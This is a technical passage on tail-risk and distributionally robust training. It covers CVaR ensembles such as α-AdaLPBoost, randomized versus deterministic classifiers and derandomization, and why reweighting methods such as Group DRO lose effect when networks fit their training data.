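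If no model can achieve a weighted error below the ensemble's current CVaR, the ensemble is optimal. Any other mix's CVaR is at least its weighted error under the same weights, and that error is an average of its members' weighted errors, so it can't be below the current CVaR either. Akkerman and colleagues describe this clear stopping point as an advantage of LPBoost over methods such as AdaBoost, a boosting algorithm that fixes each model's weight when adding it. The stopping rule is less useful with neural networks, because failing to find a better network in training doesn't prove that none exists.

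Step 3 uses validation data because networks often make few mistakes on the examples they trained on. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two datasets of small images in 10 and 100 classes, Zhai and colleagues set aside 5,000 training images. At α = 0.1, CVaR depends only on the 500 of these images with the highest loss, so the chosen λ may partly fit chance features of that sample. There is reason for caution, since Akkerman and colleagues cite several studies in which LPBoost, a boosting method that focuses on the smallest margins, did worse on new data than methods that consider the whole distribution of margins.

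### How many models are enough?

The dual weights can change abruptly from one round to the next, as they did when F was the only model and the whole majority lost its weight. LPBoost can therefore need many rounds. According to Akkerman and colleagues, the number of rounds grows in proportion to the number of training examples in the worst case. An entropy penalty, which discourages very unequal weights, makes the changes smaller and gives a much better bound on the number of rounds.

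Theorem 4 of Zhai and colleagues gives this bound for CVaR. If the new model's weighted error is at most g in every round, the ensemble's CVaR on the training data is at most g + δ after on the order of log(1/α)/δ² rounds. For α = δ = 0.1, the theorem requires about 7,400 models. Zhai and colleagues trained 50 to 100, so the bound can't explain how well their ensembles did.

Later work has reduced the computation needed in each round. *Boosting as Frank-Wolfe* (2022) proposes MLPBoost, which combines LPBoost with an entropy-penalized version and keeps a provable limit on the number of rounds. MLPBoost is designed to run as fast as LPBoost. This speed matters most when the base models are small decision trees, because when they are neural networks, training them takes most of the time.

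α-LPBoost has the further drawback that its weights depend on α, so a user who wants to try several tail sizes has to train a new set of models for each. Zhai and colleagues designed α-AdaLPBoost to avoid this. It gives each example a weight proportional to

exp(η × the number of models so far that misclassify it),

where η controls how quickly the weights change. These weights don't involve α. One set of models therefore serves every tail size, and the user only has to solve the linear program for λ again. In all their experiments η was 1, so each additional mistake multiplies an example's weight by about 2.7. An example that ten models have misclassified counts about 22,000 times as much as one that none has. If its label is wrong, later models spend most of their effort on fitting the error.

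Theorem 5 gives a guarantee for this method. If every model has a weighted error of at most g, and η is √(8 log n/T), then an equal mix of the T models has an expected loss of at most

g + √(log n/(2T))

on every training example. A limit on the highest expected loss also limits CVaR at every level. The proof treats the choice of weights as a betting problem, in which the adversary bets on the examples that the next model will misclassify. Exponential weights are a well-known strategy for such problems. Over many rounds, the adversary does almost as well as if it had always bet on the example that the models misclassified most often. Since the adversary never wins more than g in a round, the models can't misclassify any example much more often than that.

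With 45,000 training images and 100 models, the second term is 0.23, which is still large, and reducing it to 0.1 takes about 540 models. The guarantee also covers only the equal mix on the training data, whereas the method chooses λ on validation data. The weights in α-AdaLPBoost have no cap, so they can become more concentrated than CVaR at the chosen level allows, which makes a small g harder to achieve.

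With two labels, a model can easily achieve g = 0.5 by giving everyone whichever label has more weight. An equal mix of a model that always predicts the first label and one that always predicts the second is equivalent to a coin flip, so its CVaR is 0.5 at every level. At α = 0.1, this is better than the best mix of F and G. A low CVaR therefore doesn't show that an ensemble has learned anything, and a useful guarantee needs a g well below 0.5.

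### What the experiments found

Zhai and colleagues tested α-AdaLPBoost on COMPAS, CelebA (photographs of celebrities), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They used a three-layer network for COMPAS and larger image networks for the rest, and ran each experiment with five random seeds. They report better tail performance on all four datasets than training methods that produce a single deterministic model. They also acknowledge that accuracy for the majority falls.

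Training 30 base models took only three to six times as long as ERM because the models share a warm-up and each then trains briefly. On CIFAR-10, for example, each model trains for 5,000 steps on batches of 128 images, or about 14 passes through the data.

An ensemble can easily beat a single model when α is small. A deterministic classifier has a CVaR of 1 at every α up to its error rate, which is around 32% on COMPAS in the tests by Gupta and colleagues. At α = 0.1 or 0.2, any mix of models would do better, provided that the examples they all get wrong make up less than a fraction α of the data. Testing whether the reweighting in step 1 helps therefore requires comparing the ensemble with an equal mix of ordinarily trained models.

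Gupta and colleagues, whose team overlaps with that of Zhai and colleagues, measured errors by group, which is closer to the original motivation. The groups were the classes in the image datasets and four combinations of race and gender in COMPAS. The team tested two algorithms related to α-AdaLPBoost, but not α-AdaLPBoost itself. Both build an ensemble for any convex set of weights, here a χ² ball. One is based on the Frank-Wolfe method, which mixes in a new model at each step, and the other on AdaBoost. The table shows the worst group's error rate, in percent, when training used no group labels.

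| Method | COMPAS | CIFAR-10, unequal class sizes | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 34.6 | 33.6 | 27.0 | 66.0 |
| AdaBoost | 32.6 | 40.6 | 28.7 | 72.2 |
| χ² DRO, single model | 33.7 | 31.7 | 24.7 | 65.9 |
| χ² ensemble, Frank-Wolfe | 32.5 | 32.6 | 23.4 | 63.8 |
| χ² ensemble, AdaBoost-style | 33.2 | 32.2 | 25.0 | 65.0 |

Both χ² ensembles had a lower worst-group error than ERM on every dataset, by about one to four percentage points, with almost the same average error. Ordinary AdaBoost did worse than ERM on all three image tasks, so combining models trained to focus on each other's mistakes isn't enough. A single χ² DRO model did better than both ensembles on CIFAR-10 with unequal class sizes and better than one of them on the balanced version.

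The ensembles are small, usually three to five models. The experiments used only three random seeds and did not include an equal mix of ordinarily trained networks. A larger network with ordinary training had a lower worst-group error than any of the small-model ensembles on every dataset except CIFAR-100, although it was 10 to 15 times the size of a base model. Ensembles of the larger networks reduced the worst-class error further, from 21.3% to 15.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 64.0% to 56.8% on CIFAR-100.

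Group labels helped more than mixing did. Reweighting whole classes reduced the Frank-Wolfe ensemble's worst-class error on CIFAR-100 from 63.8% to 52.9%. With labels for only 20 broader groups of five classes each, and group weights combined with a χ² ball, the error was 58.9%. A randomized ensemble can therefore supplement partial group information.

### When an ensemble collapses too

Mixing can't help if every model makes the same mistakes. The expected loss on each example is then 0 or 1 whatever the value of λ, so the error rate determines CVaR again. Partial overlap also limits the benefit of mixing. F and G are both wrong about the same three people, so every mix of them has a CVaR of 1 at α = 0.03. Reweighting is meant to prevent such overlap, but it fails if no available model can classify the shared examples correctly. The exponential weights then concentrate on those examples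 and the new models' weighted error approaches 1, so Theorem 5 gives no useful guarantee. A network that fits every training example causes the opposite problem, because it leaves no mistakes to reweight.

One response is to make the models differ by design. In *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift*, To, Wilson and colleagues (2025) keep one network to extract features and replace its final layer with several classifiers, which they train to rely on different features and examples. The method needs no group labels and often had higher worst-group accuracy than earlier methods on nine datasets. This supports the idea that diversity helps minority groups, but it provides little evidence about CVaR because the experiments measured worst-group accuracy.

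Tail-risk training also reduces to ordinary training when a majority vote replaces the random draw, because a vote always gives the same answer to the same input and the zero-one result therefore applies. The vote can still have a lower CVaR than the random draw. With equal votes, F, G and H are wrong only about the three people whom both F and G misclassify, an error rate of 3%. The vote's CVaR at α = 0.1 is then 0.3, compared with 0.43 for the random draw. But with a weight of 0.51 on F and 0.49 on G, the vote always follows F and has a CVaR of 1, compared with 0.66 for the random draw.

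Gupta and colleagues would prefer a deterministic ensemble, and they prove that with two labels the vote's worst-case error is at most twice that of the random draw. Whenever the vote is wrong on an example, models with at least half the weight are wrong, so the random draw's expected loss on that example is at least 0.5. They also show that if, for every weighting of the examples, some model has a weighted error below 0.5, then some weighted vote classifies all the training data correctly. That vote has a CVaR of zero at every level, as does any classifier without training errors.

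An ensemble helps little if the base models can represent any decision rule. Gupta and colleagues state in their Proposition 9 that, for two labels and many common uncertainty sets, the Bayes classifier is optimal even among randomized classifiers. This is true among deterministic classifiers but can fail when randomized ones are allowed. Suppose every input has label probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. For a Pearson ball of radius 1, the Bayes classifier has a DRO value of 0.2 + √0.16 = 0.6. A coin flip is wrong half the time under any reweighting, so its DRO value is lower, at 0.5.

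For CVaR, we can work out exactly when this happens. Let e be the Bayes classifier's error rate. The analysis of the logistic loss used a fraction 2e of the data in which both labels are equally common for every input. Any classifier, randomized or not, gets half of these examples wrong on average. CVaR is therefore at least e/α when α is at least 2e, and at least 0.5 when α is smaller. The Bayes classifier achieves the first bound, and a coin flip achieves the second.

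With unrestricted models, randomization lowers CVaR only when α is less than twice the Bayes error rate, and then a coin flip lowers it as much as any ensemble does. If most of the 32% error on COMPAS reflects real uncertainty about who will reoffend, a coin flip would do as well as any ensemble there for any α below about 0.6.

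## What does lower tail risk mean if predictions are random?

The equal mix of F and G has a CVaR of 0.65 when each person's loss is their chance of error over the random choice of model. Once a model is drawn for each person, every loss is 0 or 1 again, and the error rate again determines CVaR. Spreading the risk of error does not by itself reduce the number of errors.

### Three ways to compute CVaR

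For a randomized classifier, CVaR can mean any of these:

- Expected-loss CVaR averages each person's loss over the draw, then takes the worst fraction α of people. The linear programs for the ensemble minimize this quantity.
- Drawn-model CVaR assumes one draw for everybody. It is the CVaR of the model drawn, averaged over the possible draws.
- Realized CVaR assumes a fresh draw for each prediction. It is the CVaR of the zeros and ones that result.

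The table compares them for the equal mix, with F alone for reference.

| | α = 0.1 | α = 0.15 | α = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F alone | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Mix, expected-loss CVaR | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Mix, drawn-model CVaR | 1 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Mix, realized CVaR | 1 | 0.73 | 0.55 |

Only expected-loss CVaR can be lower for the mix than for F. Drawn-model CVaR is a weighted average of the members' own CVaRs, so it can't be below that of the best member. The mix gets 11% of predictions wrong, so its realized CVaR is min(1, 0.11/α) in a large population of people like these 100. Under these last two measures, the model with the fewest errors is optimal, so tail-risk training again reduces to ordinary training.

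With exactly 100 people, the mix makes between 3 and 19 errors. It makes fewer than ten about 23% of the time, so realized CVaR at α = 0.1 averages 0.96 instead of 1. This small gain comes from chance and disappears as the population grows.

Zhai and colleagues use two of these definitions. In the text, they define the CVaR of a randomized model as the expectation of the ordinary CVaR formula over the model's randomness. Taken literally, this is drawn-model CVaR, with one draw for everybody. Their equation 4 instead averages the losses over the models before the adversary chooses weights, which gives expected-loss CVaR. In their five-model example, CVaR at α = 0.1 is 1 under the text's definition and 0.2 under the equation. They report 0.2, and their proofs and algorithms also follow the equation. Their Proposition 2 would still be true under the text's definition, but no mix of models could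 then have a lower CVaR than its best member.

### Groups chosen before or after the draw

The definitions differ in when the adversary chooses the ten people. For expected-loss CVaR, it chooses before the predictions are drawn, so it picks the ten with the highest expected loss. For the other two, it chooses afterwards, so it can pick people whose predictions were wrong.

A demographic group is fixed before any model is drawn, so expected-loss CVaR gives a valid limit on the group's average error rate. The actual error rate can differ from that average, and how far depends on how often models are drawn. If a company draws one model and uses it for everyone, the minority group gets either ten errors or three. If the company draws a new model for each person, the group gets 6.5 errors on average, with a standard deviation of 1.3.

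*Derandomizing Multi-Distribution Learning* (Larsen, Montasser and Zhivotovskiy, 2024) gives an extreme example of how much worst-case error can rise when one classifier is drawn and kept. There are k inputs and k classifiers, and each classifier is wrong about a different input. Each of the k test distributions consists of a different single input. Drawing a classifier uniformly at random for each prediction gives an expected error of 1/k under every distribution, whereas any fixed classifier has an error of 1 under one of them.

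### Is it fairer to spread the risk?

If the equal mix replaces F, seven minority members whose predictions were always wrong and nine majority members whose predictions were always right each have an even chance of a correct prediction. The expected number of errors therefore rises from 10 to 11.

One argument for accepting this comes from the ethics of lotteries. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) draws on the philosopher John Broome, who held that a lottery respects the claims of people who end up with nothing, because it gave each of them a chance. The argument concerns scarce goods, and correct predictions are usually not scarce, since a correct diagnosis for one patient takes nothing from another. But if F and G are the only models available, neither is right about both the seven and the nine, so choosing a model at random resembles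 a lottery between them. *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic* (Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta, 2019) adds that people often consider a lottery fair if they trust the mechanism, whatever their own result.

The argument is stronger when many decisions about a person depend on the same model. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which systems built on shared components systematically excluded the same individuals. Suppose three employers all use F, and every error is a wrongful rejection. All three then reject the same ten people. If each employer instead draws separately from the mix, all three still reject the three people whom both models misclassify, but each of the other sixteen has a 1/8 chance of being rejected by all three. The expected number of people rejected by all three employers falls from 10 to 3 + 16/8 = 5, although the expected total number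 of wrongful rejections rises from 30 to 33.

How often this happens in practice is less clear. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) studies applicants screened by models from the company pymetrics. To isolate the effect of correlated models, it compares how often three firms all reject the same applicant with how often they all reject three randomly chosen applicants, one per firm. Very few applicants in the data were screened by the identical model at different employers, which limited the effect of employers sharing the exact same model. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that using one algorithm for all decisions raises the risk of systemic exclusion. In the example with three employers, the benefit depends on F and G failing different people and on the employers drawing independently.

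Noarov and Roth (2026) object in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* that randomization can give two identical individuals different predictions solely because of different coin flips, and that it makes a system harder to audit and its results harder to reproduce. Randomization also doesn't reduce the number of people harmed. Someone who cared only about spreading the risk would have to prefer predicting by coin flip, which has a lower expected-loss CVaR at α = 0.1 than the mix but makes about 50 errors instead of 11. Spreading risk more evenly can justify some extra errors, but expected-loss CVaR alone doesn't limit how many.

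### Majority voting

In the five-model example, at most one model is wrong about any person. The other four outvote it, so a majority vote makes no errors. Its CVaR is 0 at every level, while the random draw has an error rate of 10%. The collapse still applies to votes, but it does no harm here because the vote with the fewest errors makes none.

With two labels, voting rounds each person's expected loss to 0 if it is below one half and to 1 if it is above. Voting therefore helps when only a minority of the models are wrong about any one person, and hurts when most of them are wrong about the same people. Suppose there are three equally weighted models and 100 people, and two of the three models are wrong about each of nine people, with no other mistakes. Using one model drawn at random gives six errors on average, while voting always gives nine and raises CVaR at α = 0.09 from 0.67 to 1.

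Cotter and colleagues analyze voting as a case of thresholding, which predicts the positive label whenever the randomized classifier would do so with probability above one half. If that probability equals the true probability of a positive label, thresholding gives the Bayes classifier and minimizes errors. The weights of a CVaR ensemble need not produce the true probability, because the linear program chooses them to lower tail risk. The vote can then behave very differently from the randomized classifier. For example, if the randomized classifier predicts the positive label with probability 0.51 for everyone, the vote always predicts it.

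Cotter and colleagues also show that thresholding changes a group's error rate by at most the group's average of min(f(x), 1 − f(x)), where f(x) is the probability of a positive prediction. With weights of 0.51 on F and 0.49 on G, the vote always follows F, which raises the minority's error rate from 65.7% to 100%. The bound is 0.7 × 0.49 = 0.343, exactly equal to this increase.

Their experiments show a similar effect on real data. They trained small ensembles of linear models on six datasets, constrained to have similar true positive rates for a protected group and for the whole population. Thresholding reproduced the ensemble poorly on three of them. On the task of predicting who would pass the bar exam, thresholding changed the gap between the protected group and the whole population by up to 0.11 on test data. On COMPAS, it stayed very close to the ensemble.

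### Applying until a model says yes

Zhai and colleagues warn that people can game a randomized model by using it repeatedly. Someone who is refused a credit card can keep applying until the random draw picks a model that approves the application. Zhai and colleagues leave open how to lower tail risk in this setting.

Suppose a bank picks one of five models at random for each application, and each model wrongly approves a different tenth of the applicants who will default. If everyone applies once, the bank approves 10% of future defaulters. But half of the future defaulters have one model that would approve them, and so a 20% chance at each attempt. After ten attempts each, the bank has approved about 45% of all future defaulters. With unlimited attempts, it eventually approves everyone whom at least one model would approve. Retrying also helps applicants whom only some of the models wrongly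 reject, but not those whom all five reject.

Cotter and colleagues give the example of a random spam filter that stops a message 99% of the time. If the draws are independent, a spammer who sends 100 copies has a 63% chance of getting at least one through, and 300 copies raise this to 95%.

Fixing the draw for each input prevents this, but a spammer can still change the spacing in the message and get a new draw. Treating similar inputs alike offers more protection. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) studies how to remove the randomness while still treating similar inputs alike, and describes this as a significant protection against people who alter their features to get a better outcome. But if employers share a fixed draw, an honest applicant who is wrongly rejected is again rejected everywhere.

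### Replacing the draw with a fixed rule

Hashing, which Cotter and colleagues study, is another way besides voting to make a randomized classifier deterministic. It computes a fixed but random-looking number between 0 and 1 from each input and predicts the positive label if f(x) is at least that number. The same input always gets the same prediction, and across many inputs the share of positive predictions stays close to what the random draw would give.

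The method needs a population in which no single input is too common. Suppose two groups each spread evenly over 10,000 distinct inputs. If the hash has enough possible values, the theorem implies that, with probability at least 90%, both groups' error rates stay within about 2.2 percentage points of the randomized classifier's. But if one input makes up 20% of the data and the classifier flips a coin on it, then for some labeling and loss, every deterministic classifier's average loss differs from the randomized classifier's by at least 0.1. *Optimal Binary Classification Beyond Accuracy* (2021) shows that, for some performance measures, randomized classifiers can systematically outperform deterministic ones when many examples share the same label probability.

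Hashing can also give nearly identical people different predictions. Cotter and colleagues suggest grouping similar inputs into clusters and hashing the clusters instead. This requires deciding what counts as similar, and using fewer clusters weakens the guarantee. *Agnostic Learning by Imitating* (2026) gives a general version of this method, which divides the inputs into pieces of small probability and fixes one independently drawn predictor for each piece.

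None of this preserves the low CVaR. Hashing the mix of F and G keeps the minority's error rate near 65% in a large population, because the minority is a group named in advance. But the resulting deterministic classifier has an error rate of about 11%, so its CVaR at α = 0.1 is 1. The theorem applies only to a limited list of groups, while CVaR is the highest average loss among all groups of sufficient size, including the group made up of the new classifier's mistakes.

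Later work shows that making predictions deterministic often requires no extra data. Noarov and Roth study multicalibration, which requires forecasts to match observed frequencies within many groups. If no input ever repeats, they argue, nobody can tell whether the random choices were made in advance. For common inputs, their method first uses the training data to narrow the range of allowed forecasts, which leaves less randomness to remove. The resulting deterministic predictor needs no more data than the best randomized ones, up to logarithmic factors. Okoroafor (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle*, obtains a similar result for predictors that must do nearly as well in every group as the best classifier for that group. That method divides the inputs into cells using an order on them, which a computer must be able to evaluate.

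Even with enough data, making a randomized classifier deterministic can be computationally hard. Larsen and colleagues study multi-distribution learning, which resembles Group DRO because its goal is low worst-case error over k distributions. Efficient algorithms for this problem output randomized classifiers. Under a standard assumption of complexity theory, Larsen and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can always produce a deterministic classifier with the same guarantee, even when given the distributions. Taking a majority vote over efficiently trained models therefore cannot be a general solution.

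The proof uses distributions that disagree about the label of the same input. If each input has the same label probabilities in every distribution and the set of inputs is finite, an algorithm by Larsen and colleagues can remove the randomness efficiently. It takes extra samples from each distribution to find the inputs for which one label is clearly more likely, and gives them that label. For each of the remaining inputs, it fixes one random prediction, because these inputs are too rare or their labels too evenly split to change the error much.

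Groups defined by class label violate the condition, because the same input has label 1 when it appears in class 1 and label 0 when it appears in class 0. The positive result therefore doesn't apply to them. The hardness result doesn't establish whether the two-class case is hard either, because it concerns how the difficulty grows with the number of distributions.

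## What happens when a network fits every training example?

Worst-case and tail-risk training can also reduce to ordinary training under a smooth loss, if the network is large enough to fit all its training data. The loss on every example is then close to zero, and so are the average loss, CVaR and the loss of the worst group. Restricting the adversary to reweighting whole groups does not prevent this, because any weighted average of near-zero losses is also near zero. Robust training can still lead to a different model if the network is kept from fitting the data perfectly, or if the loss is shaped so that the adversary's weights still affect which model is learned.

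### A tie at zero

Losses are never negative, so a low average training loss also limits every reweighted average. If that average is ε, CVaR at level α is at most ε/α, and the average loss in a group with share p is at most ε/p. With ε = 0.0001, CVaR at α = 0.1 is at most 0.001, and a group that makes up 1% of the data has an average loss of at most 0.01.

Suppose two networks both memorize the labels of the 100 people in the running example. On new people, one misclassifies 60% of the minority and the other 20%. Both have zero loss on the training data, so ERM, CVaR, DRO and Group DRO all give them the same score, whereas with the zero-one loss the robust objectives at least ranked classifiers by error rate until they saturated. Which network training produces therefore depends on the starting point, the optimizer and when training stops.

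### Group DRO with and without regularization

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, compared ERM with Group DRO, which minimizes the loss of the worst group, on three datasets in which a misleading feature usually goes with the label:

- Waterbirds has 4,795 training photographs of birds on artificial backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear on water, and only 56 appear on land.
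- In CelebA, the task is to tell blond hair from dark hair. Blond men are the smallest group, with 1,387 of 162,770 training images.
- In MultiNLI, the model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" often accompany contradictions. The smallest group, implied sentences with a negation, has 1,521 of 206,175 examples.

The team fine-tuned standard pretrained networks, ResNet50 for the images and BERT for the text. The table gives the percent accuracy on the worst group in the test data.

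| Training | Waterbirds: ERM | Waterbirds: Group DRO | CelebA: ERM | CelebA: Group DRO | MultiNLI: ERM | MultiNLI: Group DRO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Strong ℓ2 penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 | – | – |
| Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 | 66.0 | 77.7 |
| Tuned on validation data | 63.7 | 91.4 | 47.8 | 88.9 | 66.4 | 77.7 |

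Under standard training, both methods classified at least 99% of the training examples correctly even in the worst group. Their test results were almost the same on CelebA and MultiNLI, but differed by 17 points on Waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues conclude that Group DRO brings no improvement in this setting, which doesn't fit the Waterbirds result. Two training runs can end at different networks even when their objectives are tied, and Group DRO may have reached a better one as its loss approached zero.

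An ℓ2 penalty adds a multiple of the squared size of the parameters to the objective. Raising this multiple from the usual 0.0001 to 1 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA kept the networks from fitting every training example. ERM then fit the small groups poorly, and its accuracy on the worst training group of Waterbirds fell to 35.7%. Group DRO kept 97.5% accuracy on the worst training group, and most of it carried over to the test data. A stronger penalty did not help BERT, but early stopping did.

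Regularization made ERM worse on the image datasets, so the rows with a strong penalty or early stopping exaggerate the advantage of Group DRO. The last row is a fairer comparison because each method uses its best settings. There, Group DRO still leads ERM by 28, 41 and 11 points, though its average accuracy is one to four points lower. Much of the gain on images does not require an adversary. Giving every group the same fixed total weight, with the same tuning, reached 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, but only 64.8% on MultiNLI, slightly below ERM.

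Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and test data. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, the gap was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add C/√n_g to the loss of a group with n_g examples before taking the maximum. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss of a group of 56 and 0.03 to that of a group of 3,600, so training gives the small group more weight. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%. The correction is the same for every model, so it can't distinguish between two networks that both have zero training loss, and the method still needs regularization.

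### Why the final model ignores the weights

Four of the five researchers behind the CVaR ensemble method later studied the problem in theory. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, define generalized reweighting as any method that gives example i a weight qᵢ at each step and then takes a gradient step on

Σ qᵢ ℓᵢ.

The weights may stay fixed or follow the losses, so the class includes ERM, CVaR, f-divergence DRO and Group DRO.

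Take linear regression with the squared loss and more parameters than examples. The gradient of the loss on an example is a multiple of its input, so training can change the parameters only by adding multiples of the training inputs. Suppose that there are three parameters, all starting at zero, and two examples: input (1, 0, 1) with target 1 and input (0, 1, 1) with target 0. At every step the parameters equal

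u(1, 0, 1) + v(0, 1, 1)

for some u and v. Only u = 2/3 and v = −1/3 fit both targets. The weights affect how fast u and v approach these values, but not the values themselves.

Zhai and colleagues prove (Theorem 1) that if the inputs are linearly independent and the training loss goes to zero, the final model depends only on the starting point and the training examples. In a test with six images of digits (five zeros and a one), ERM, fixed group weights and Group DRO all reached the same parameters.

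The result extends to very wide, fully connected networks, because their parameters move so little in training that a linear model approximates each network. At any test input, the difference between the reweighted network and the ERM network shrinks as width grows, at least as fast as the width to the power −1/4. The proof requires each example's weight to settle at a positive constant. CVaR generally violates this condition because it gives zero weight to examples outside the tail, so the theorem for wide networks does not cover it. Theorem 1 still covers CVaR in linear regression when the training loss goes to zero.

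Classification needs a different argument because the logistic loss never reaches zero. The parameters grow forever and only their direction settles. For a large margin m, the loss is close to exp(−m), and a weight w turns it into

w exp(−m) = exp(−(m − log w)).

A weight of 10 on an example therefore has the same effect as subtracting 2.3 from its margin. This matters when margins are around 5 but hardly matters when they are around 500. The direction of the model's parameters approaches that of the max-margin classifier, which makes the smallest margin as large as possible for parameters of a given size. Zhai and colleagues prove this for linear models whenever the example weights converge to positive constants, extending earlier work on fixed weights.

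The theorems do not cover nonlinear networks trained on the logistic loss without a penalty, because the parameters keep growing, which makes the linear approximation inaccurate. Practitioners train many deep classifiers much like this, so the evidence for those classifiers comes from experiments such as the ones on CelebA.

### How much regularization is enough?

Zhai and colleagues also analyze a penalty on the distance between the parameters and their starting values. For wide networks and the squared loss, if the penalized network still reaches a training loss below ε, its predictions differ from those of unpenalized ERM by at most order √ε, so raising this limit tenfold requires a hundredfold increase in training loss. In the test with six images, the three methods reached the same parameters with a penalty coefficient of 0.1 but different parameters with a coefficient of 10.

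With the logistic loss the guarantee is weaker. The penalized network predicts the same label as the max-margin model wherever the latter's output is larger than a constant times

1/√(−log 2ε).

Halving this cutoff requires reducing ε from 0.05 to 0.00005, so a network with fairly low training loss can still disagree with the max-margin model on many inputs.

Zhai and colleagues say that regularization must significantly lower training performance to make a difference. The theorems imply this for training loss, but training accuracy can stay high. The strongly penalized Group DRO network on Waterbirds classified 99.1% of its training images correctly.

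Early stopping works because the weights affect the order in which a network learns, even when they don't affect the final result. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small image network on four digits, two with 100 images each and two with 10. Under ordinary training, the network separated the two common digits by step 40, common from rare digits by step 150, and the two rare digits only at step 183. With weights inversely proportional to class size, the network made balanced progress on all three distinctions by step 70.

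Their simplified model replaces the network with a product of two matrices and uses the squared loss. If the common classes have R times as many examples as the rare ones, ordinary training takes √R times as long to tell the rare classes apart as the common ones (about 3.2 times as long when R = 10). Stopping between those times leaves the model able to distinguish only the common classes. Weights inversely proportional to the square root of class size make the two times equal, which prevents this. If training continues, weighted and ordinary training end at the same predictions.

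### Losses that keep the weights relevant

In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) attribute the failure of importance weighting to the exponential tail of the usual losses. They replace it with a polynomial tail, so the loss falls like 1/m^a for large margins m, where a > 0. A weight w then has the same effect as dividing the margin by w^(1/a). This division matters just as much when all margins are large, unlike the subtraction of log w that the weight produces with an exponential tail.

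Two examples with inputs of equal length at right angles show the difference. Under the logistic loss, training makes their margins equal in the limit, whatever their weights. With a = 1 and a weight of w on the second example, the limit minimizes

1/m₁ + w/m₂ subject to m₁² + m₂² = 1,

which gives m₂/m₁ = w^(1/3). A weight of 8 doubles the second example's margin relative to the first.

The same cube root appears in the main theorem of Wang and colleagues, which concerns linear classifiers, two clusters of inputs and far more dimensions than examples. One class has τ times as many training examples, but both are equally common at test time. If the weight on the rare class is about τ³ and the clusters are far enough apart, the test error goes to zero as the problem grows. For a ratio of ten to one, that weight is about 1,000, while the textbook correction is 10. Under severe imbalance, the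 max-margin classifier's test error stays at 1/8 or more.

Wang and colleagues kept training networks after they reached perfect training accuracy on two tasks. One was to tell cats from dogs with ten times as many cats, and the other used 2% of CelebA, with only 33 images in the smallest group. Weights had little effect with cross-entropy but clearly helped with the polynomial loss, whose test accuracy was up to nine points higher. Early stopping also improved cross-entropy, after which the polynomial loss kept a statistically significant lead only on cats and dogs. On that task, a rival loss that rescales the outputs for each class was two points better after extensive tuning. On CelebA, Group DRO had a worst-group accuracy eight points higher with the polynomial loss than with the rival loss.

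*Reweighting Improves Conditional Risk Bounds* (2025) proves that a suitable weighting can give a tighter bound on the error in selected regions of the input space, where the model can be confident. This doesn't contradict Zhai and colleagues, who compare the end points of training rather than the statistical error of the exact minimizers. The tighter bound also requires a carefully designed weight function, which CVaR and DRO don't supply.

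### Do robust objectives help pretrained models?

Since the limit depends on the starting point and the data, Zhai and colleagues recommend more training data and better pretraining to help small groups. Results by To and colleagues fit this advice. They compared two versions of ERM, one with a stronger network, on nine datasets. The stronger network had higher worst-group accuracy on seven, and average worst-group accuracy across all nine rose from 60% to 68% without any robust objective.

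Robust objectives had mixed results in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026), which studies pretrained models for tables of data. The paper's scores below are averages over five datasets for methods that use no group labels.

| Method | Mean score | Worst-group score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ERM, plain neural network | 72.1 | 44.7 |
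| XGBoost | 72.9 | 46.0 |
| CVaR | 69.1 | 45.6 |
| χ² DRO | 70.0 | 47.8 |
| KL DRO | 69.0 | 43.2 |

χ² DRO improved the worst group by three points over the plain network and lost two on average. XGBoost, which builds ensembles of decision trees without a robust objective, did better than CVaR and KL DRO on both counts. The averages hide large differences. KL DRO was nearly ten points better than the plain network for the worst group on one dataset and nine points worse on another.

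*STaR-DRO* (2026) reports more encouraging results from fine-tuning a large language model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, with known groups. Standard group-based DRO lowered validation loss compared with ordinary fine-tuning, and a variant that puts bounded extra weight on groups with excess loss lowered it by another 34% on average. The variant beat ordinary fine-tuning in all nine groups. These results are compatible with the theorems, which concern the limit of long training, because fine-tuning of language models usually stops after a few passes through the data. The comparison also uses cross-entropy, which can fall when wrong answers become less confident, even if the number of wrong answers stays the same.

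There is good evidence that Group DRO with known groups and suitable regularization can beat ERM on pretrained networks such as ResNet50 and BERT. The evidence for CVaR and DRO over single examples is much weaker, and most of the evidence from the largest models is about the loss.

### Consequences for latent groups and ensembles

Structural DRO adds the spread between group losses to the average loss. Both terms are zero for a network that has memorized the training data, so the choice of groups and radius no longer matters. To protect a group with structural DRO, a user therefore has to regularize the network or stop training early, and choose the penalty or stopping time by group error on validation data. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that Group DRO needs group labels for all training and validation examples.

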